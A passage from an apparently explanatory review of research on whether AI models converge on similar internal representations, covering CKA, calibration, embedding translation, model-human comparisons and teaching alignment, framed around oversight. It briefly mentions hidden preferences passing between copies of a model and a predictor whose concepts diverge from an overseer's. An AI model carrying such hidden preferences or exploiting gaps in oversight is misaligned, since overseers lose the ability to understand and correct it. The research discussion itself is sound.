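| Bus | 11 | 21 |
| Rose | 20 | 10 |
| Tulip | 21 | 11 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the agreement for k = 1 is perfect. But model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the plants, while model B puts the plants between the animals and the vehicles. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) detects this difference by making a table for each model of how similar every pair of words is, measured relative to the average word, and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. The result here is about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same arrangement up to scale.

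Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. An experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between, and checks whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which this worked for two image networks, one trained on objects and one on places, though early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

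A high score on any of these measures can hide an important difference. Nearest-neighbour agreement ignores distances, and CKA gives most weight to the largest differences between items. Stitching tests only what the later layers use, so the stitched network may work perfectly even if the first network represents whether a program leaks passwords and the second never uses that information. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also points out that a measure that ignores every reversible linear transformation generally can't tell two models apart once both have at least as many activations per layer as there are test items.

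### Whether better models are more alike

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models about which items were neighbours, but the highest agreement was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

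Part of the trend in some measures comes from the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with the number of activations per layer even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs and so more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and found the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

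(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour agreement it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement.

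Researchers disagree about whether this convergence is only local or also global. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of connections. These networks also matched more closely between larger models, which suggested global convergence. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the connections two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the earlier nearest-neighbour one. It also found that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. When fixed layers were compared instead, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so the paper treats global convergence as an open question.

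You et al. also tested whether models agree on distances by reducing the credit for each shared neighbour according to how much its relative distance differed between the models. With a mild penalty, under which a 10% difference keeps 91% of the credit, the average score was still 86% of the original. With a penalty so strict that even a 1% difference loses most of the credit, the average score fell to 6% of the original. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the penalty grew, which is more informative than the low score itself, since almost any two models would do badly on such a strict test.

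The most serious challenge is that measured agreement can depend on the number of items compared. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with millions of images a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for one vision model and one language model, but agreement on the nearest 1% of items stayed about the same.

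Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to that. The stricter test can't explain all of the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain it either. When Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for another set of images, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words.

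They also tested whether the original trend had continued in a set of 55 language models. Recent models that scored better on reasoning benchmarks did not agree more with the vision model, although the trend partly continued on two benchmarks of ordinary language prediction. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models that predict how a scene will change, with limits that depend on their architecture.

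There is therefore good evidence that models agree on broad categories, but they agree much less on fine distinctions, at least between images and text. This is a problem for oversight, which often depends on fine distinctions. A person and a predictor might both group diamonds with jewels but differ over what separates a diamond on the pedestal from a perfect image of one. The hidden preferences passed easily between copies of a model but only weakly between model families, which also suggests that similar models differ in detail.

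### Translating without a dictionary

A stronger test of similarity is to translate one model's representations into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text embeddings, which represent a whole text instead of a single token. Its method, vec2vec, takes a million embeddings from each model, made from different texts, and infers the translation from the shape of the two collections.

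The translator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Translating an embedding and then translating it back must also return roughly the original, and embeddings that were similar before translation must stay similar afterwards. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these requirements, the translations almost never matched the right text.

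In the test, the translator converted a text's embedding from the first model, and the result was compared with 8,192 embeddings from the second. The table shows how often the closest embedding belonged to the same text, and the average rank of the correct embedding. Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096.

| Translation | Texts | Cosine similarity | Correct match | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
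| Granite to GTE | Questions and answers | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Granite to GTE | Medical records | 0.85 | 8% | 346 |
| GTR to E5 | Questions and answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| CLIP to Granite | Questions and answers | 0.74 | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and answers | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

The best pair, Stella and GTE, reached a cosine similarity of 0.92 and matched every text. But both models build on the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched perfectly even without translation. The first row is more impressive because Granite, GTR and GTE build on three different models, and matching without translation failed completely there.

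The translator was trained only on questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, its average cosine similarity stayed about as high, but the translation from Granite to GTE picked out the right record only 8% of the time. Medical records are probably so similar that a small error is enough to mistake one for another. Translating to or from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, was also harder, especially translating to it.

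This method is attractive for eliciting a model's knowledge because it needs no labelled examples. People can't label the cases in which a camera would fool them, but a translator that relied only on the shape of two sets of concepts wouldn't need those labels. However, nobody can supply a million of a person's concepts as lists of numbers. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of embeddings from one model from a million to 10,000, the rate of correct matches fell from 92% to 1%. Their models also all learned from human text with similar objectives, and their version of the Platonic hypothesis covers only models that share an objective and a type of data.

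### Models and people

On most measures, larger models are also closer to people, although models could converge on one another without this happening. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with human participants across many psychology experiments. Among models with public weights, the match with people's answers rose with model size, with correlations of 0.81 for text, 0.73 for images and 0.81 for video. But in 94% of the experiments, the models matched people less well than one half of the participants matched the other half. The match was worst for video and tended to be weaker in tests of physical reasoning.

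*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models came closer to human ratings of words on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). Comparisons with brain activity have the same problem with size as CKA. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which larger models' apparent advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the number of activations.

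Training on human judgements can close some of the gap between models and people. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), stronger models began closer to people's judgements of which things are similar, but after training, models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters all reached about 56% or 57% accuracy. The paper suggests that they got no higher because each judgement was explained by a single criterion in training, whereas people weigh several.

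It is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the world and how much from human data. Today's models learn from text, photographs and code that people produced, and developers often design them to behave like people. That would make their concepts resemble ours even if many other sets of concepts predicted the world equally well. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, formed some concepts that grandmasters had to be taught. If models come to learn more from their own experience, their concepts may become less like ours, though none of these studies tests that.

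Similar representations would also not guarantee similar behaviour. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that a model can understand a text split into unusual tokens and still respond to it differently than when the text is split in the usual way. Making the model's representations of the two versions more similar did not always make its behaviour consistent.

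### How much similarity teaching needs

An overseer needs to share only enough of a model's representation for the feedback to work. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) measured how representational alignment between teacher and student trades off against the teacher's accuracy. In their task, the teacher and student each see the same items arranged on a grid, and each item belongs to a category. The teacher shows the student the label of the item nearest the middle of each category, and the student then has to categorize the rest. The experimenters could make the teacher less accurate by changing some of its labels, or less aligned with the student by swapping items on the teacher's grid.

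A simpler version with ten items in a row shows why alignment matters. Suppose the student sees them in order, items 1 to 5 are red and 6 to 10 are blue, and the student gives each item the colour of the nearest one revealed. A teacher who knows every colour but sees the items in a different order might reveal items 1 and 6, and the student then wrongly labels items 4 and 5 blue. A teacher who sees the items in the student's order might reveal items 3 and 8, and the student then labels all the others correctly, even though this teacher mistakenly thinks item 5 is blue.

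Sucholutsky and colleagues found this pattern in simulations and in an experiment in which computer teachers taught 480 people. People did about as well with an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 as with one that had an alignment of 0.8 but got 40% of the labels wrong. Better alignment generally helped at a given error rate. The pattern was less clear when each column of the grid was a category, partly because many participants didn't simply copy the nearest label.

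These numbers don't give a threshold for AI oversight. Alignment here means only how closely the two grids match. The teacher gives one lesson, and the student can't ask questions or learn that the teacher is unreliable. The teacher and student also share the same items and categories, so the experiment covers feedback that is applied in the wrong place but not distinctions that one side can't express.

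A teacher can improve its alignment with a student by working out how the student sees the items and choosing examples to suit. In further simulations, this worked very well for one student, but the benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because students with different grids needed different examples.
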